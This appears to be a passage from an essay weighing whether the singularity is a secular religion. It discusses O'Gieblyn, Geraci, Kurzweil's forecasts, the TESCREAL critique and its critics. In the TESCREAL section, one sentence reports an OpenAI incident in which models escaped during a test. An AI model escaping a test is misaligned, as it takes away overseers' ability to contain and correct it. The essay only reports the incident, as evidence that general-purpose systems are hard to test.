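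Meghan O'Gieblyn believed in Christian prophecy and later in Kurzweil's account of history. In an essay reposted by the Oxford Martin School, she recalls that her Bible school teachers divided history into stages and placed the present in the next-to-last one, before Christ's return. A few years after losing her faith, she borrowed a book by Kurzweil and carried it everywhere. By her account, it divided history into six stages and placed the present in the fifth. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, an interview about her 2021 book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, she says she noticed the similarity only years later, partly because most transhumanists call themselves atheists.

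Her story is good evidence that the singularity can replace a lost religion. It doesn't show that most believers come to it that way, or that Kurzweil did.

### How much comes from Christianity

Some of the likeness is inherited, since Teilhard was a priest and influenced Huxley. O'Gieblyn traces it further back, to Christians such as the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who looked for an elixir that would do for the body what the resurrection was supposed to do. She also finds the word "transhuman" in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, describing the change in Dante's body as he rises into heaven. She concludes that transhumanist theories are "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.

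This history supports her conclusion about transhumanism much better than it supports a similar one about the intelligence explosion. Nobody has shown that I. J. Good took his argument from a religious writer, and his argument contains no promise of eternal life.

Geraci makes a stronger claim, that belief in uploading and transcendent computers results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. His evidence is mostly the parallels between them. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a more specific parallel. In Revelation, Christ rules the Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it. Moravec's future also has two stages, a comfortable life on Earth and then the end of biological life. Geraci and Robinson call the influence obvious, but Moravec had another reason to expect two stages. He thought machines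 would work for people before outgrowing them, and anyone who assumes that will predict a pleasant period followed by a more worrying one. A shared detail that Moravec had no other reason to include would be much better evidence of influence.

Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction authors influenced Moravec. They are a more direct source, and any Christian ideas may therefore have reached him secondhand. Geraci also concedes that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted that people would want to upload their minds. The connection is visible only in hindsight, which is also true of many of the precursors in Danaylov's list.

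Geraci's comparison with Japan comes closer to testing his theory that hopes of a digital heaven come from Judaism and Christianity. If he is right, those hopes should be less common where other religions shaped the culture. In Shinto, objects can have sacred power, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci finds that Japanese people tend to welcome robots into everyday life, with much less talk of leaving the body behind. This fits his theory, but Japan is only one country, and he says the comparison needs considerably more data.

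### Where the likeness fails

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil admitted that his forecast looked somewhat like a religious one, but said he had come to it by timing his inventions, not by searching for a substitute faith. Yet he also wrote in the book that we need a new religion. Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

Other people reply that the charge is too broad to matter. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Geraci's definition of religion is also too broad. He takes it from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. A debate about legal rights for chimpanzees might fit that definition. If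 the word covers that much, calling the singularity a religion doesn't imply that it is irrational.

The comparison also fits some believers far better than others.

| | Book of Revelation | Kurzweil | MIRI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the present age | God's intervention | The merger of people and machines | The first superhuman AI |
| Can people prevent it? | No | Hardly | Yes, with an international ban |
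| What happens to death | It ends for the faithful | It ends for people who merge | It comes for everyone, by default |
| Who judges | God | Nobody | Nobody |

Transhumanism attracted O'Gieblyn partly because it had no divine judge. At Bible school she couldn't accept that a good God would let people suffer for ever when they had no choice about their salvation. She writes that transhumanism offered redemption "without the thorny problems of divine justice". But in Revelation, the judgment is largely the point, because it finally gives the persecuted and their persecutors what they deserve. Kurzweil's future doesn't correct past wrongs, and cruelty doesn't disqualify anyone from uploading their mind.

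Gray's explanation also doesn't account well for fear of AI. A wish to live forever might lead people to believe in uploading, but it doesn't explain why someone would believe that AI will kill everybody. Yudkowsky still believed in an intelligence explosion after he decided that it would probably be deadly, so hope can't have been his only reason. Revelation is frightening too, but the faithful can expect God to save them, whereas MIRI's staff expect to die with everyone else if they fail.

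The other big difference is that people can test parts of the mechanism. Geraci grants that technical progress can be measured, which makes Kurzweil's graphs more promising than a vision in the night. He still thinks the religious connections count against the forecast, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true.

The argument from track records depends on which forecasts we group together. Apocalyptic visions have a terrible record, while forecasts based on computing trends have a fairly good one, and Kurzweil's forecast belongs to both groups. The record is also biased against predictions of human extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct one. Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and he doubted that Kurzweil's work at Google on suggested email replies would lead to godlike machines. He underestimated what language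 programs would soon do, but he still looks right about mind uploading, which remains remote.

### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attributed companies' desire to build AGI to a group of ideologies they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2010 programme for spreading artificial minds through the universe. Rationalism refers to a community that formed around Yudkowsky and tries to reason better. Longtermists think our effect on the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

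*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, gives the main claim of Gebru and Torres's paper, that the values behind AGI are largely "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within a single generation. They regard the TESCREAL groups as examples of this second wave.

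Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* reviews their evidence. Julian Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after his essay on transhumanism. In 1996, leading members of the extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that reporters would call the movement neo-Nazi. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100. The same donors also appear repeatedly. Companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, supplied $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first year.

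This evidence shows that eugenic attitudes survived in some of these circles, and that people from them paid for much of the early work on AGI. It does much less to explain why anyone wants AGI. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, the researchers who named artificial intelligence hoped for machines that could do the most advanced human thinking. Companies also have a simpler motive, since a machine that could do any job would be worth an enormous amount in wages.

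Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. A list of famous people who belong to several groups doesn't show how typical they are, because they were chosen for belonging to several.

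Brennan grants that these people share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, saying the two parties disagree about nearly everything except liberal democracy. The comparison partly supports Gebru and Torres, because liberal democracy is an ideology even though its supporters quarrel. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres similarly uses common origins to explain the split between people who promote AI and people who fear it. But we can't infer what someone wants to do from the assumptions they share with others. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what MIRI wants.

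One of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on the history. Engineers normally test a system against the job it is supposed to do, and a machine meant to do everything has no specific job to test against. Developers can still test for particular dangers, but no list of tests covers every use. OpenAI's July incident, in which its models escaped during a test, supports this concern.

People have also used the history to dismiss work on AI risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes critics who think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) still relies on this argument, and adds that fear of an apocalypse makes these groups want to build AGI first. That is fairly plausible, since the companies competing to build it all claim to be the careful one. It is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't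 suggest that the danger is imaginary.

### Becker and the promise of endless growth

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, combined the two criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that treats every problem as a technical one, promises the industry permanent growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. He devotes much of the book to whether these promises can be kept, arguing, for example, that Mars would be a dreadful place to live and that exponential trends always end.

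Becker is right that growth can't last forever. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. At 3% growth a year, they would need the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years. That rules out endless growth in one solar system, but it is little evidence about the next 20 years, when Kurzweil and many AI researchers expect the important changes. To show that AI won't surpass people by 2045, Becker would need evidence that the limits are close.

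### When origins matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which scientists rightly use in almost every field.

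The fallacy doesn't affect claims about motives. If Gebru and Torres want to show why some people desire AGI, the history of those people is the right evidence. The reasoning becomes fallacious when somebody concludes from that history that AGI is impossible or harmless.

The origins of a belief can also affect how far to trust the person who holds it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a singularity is coming, and you learn that a well-informed person expects one. If she would be three times as likely to expect it if it were coming than if it weren't, your estimate should rise to 43%. But if she would have believed it whatever the evidence, because she badly wants to live forever, your estimate should stay at 20%, since her belief is not evidence for or against the claim.

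The same test applies to sceptics. Someone who rejects the singularity because it sounds like religion would reject it whether or not it were true, so their doubt is no better evidence than O'Gieblyn's early enthusiasm.

### Two forecasts from one man

Kurzweil is a useful case because he based some forecasts on measured trends and others on a theory of history. He also had a strong personal reason to want both kinds to come true. According to O'Gieblyn, Kurzweil has kept a collection of his late father's belongings and hopes to use it to recreate his father with AI.

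The first forecast is about the price of computing. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted how much computing $1,000 would buy in about 2023, and his figure turned out to be more than ten times too high. His wishes may have influenced the forecast, but anyone could still check it against the evidence.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 looks less sensitive to evidence. The computing power he expected $1,000 to buy by then is about 36 doublings beyond Nvidia's $999 card, even at the card's lowest precision. At the recent rate of one doubling every 15 months, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2070. At ordinary precision, and with a doubling every 21 months, the date would be closer to 2096. Yet Kurzweil kept 2045 in his 2024 book. He might answer that AI will soon speed up chip design. That could well be true, but then the date depends on something like Good's argument rather than on the graph.

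The other forecast is that intelligence will spread from Earth and fill the universe. As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil started with a pattern in computer hardware and turned it into the purpose of the cosmos. The religious comparison fits him best here, because he would probably keep this belief despite almost any evidence that emerged by 2045. If one technology slows down, he expects another to take over, and if the milestones come late, the forecast still has plenty of time to come true. O'Gieblyn remembers that the pastors of her childhood were always announcing new dates for the Rapture.
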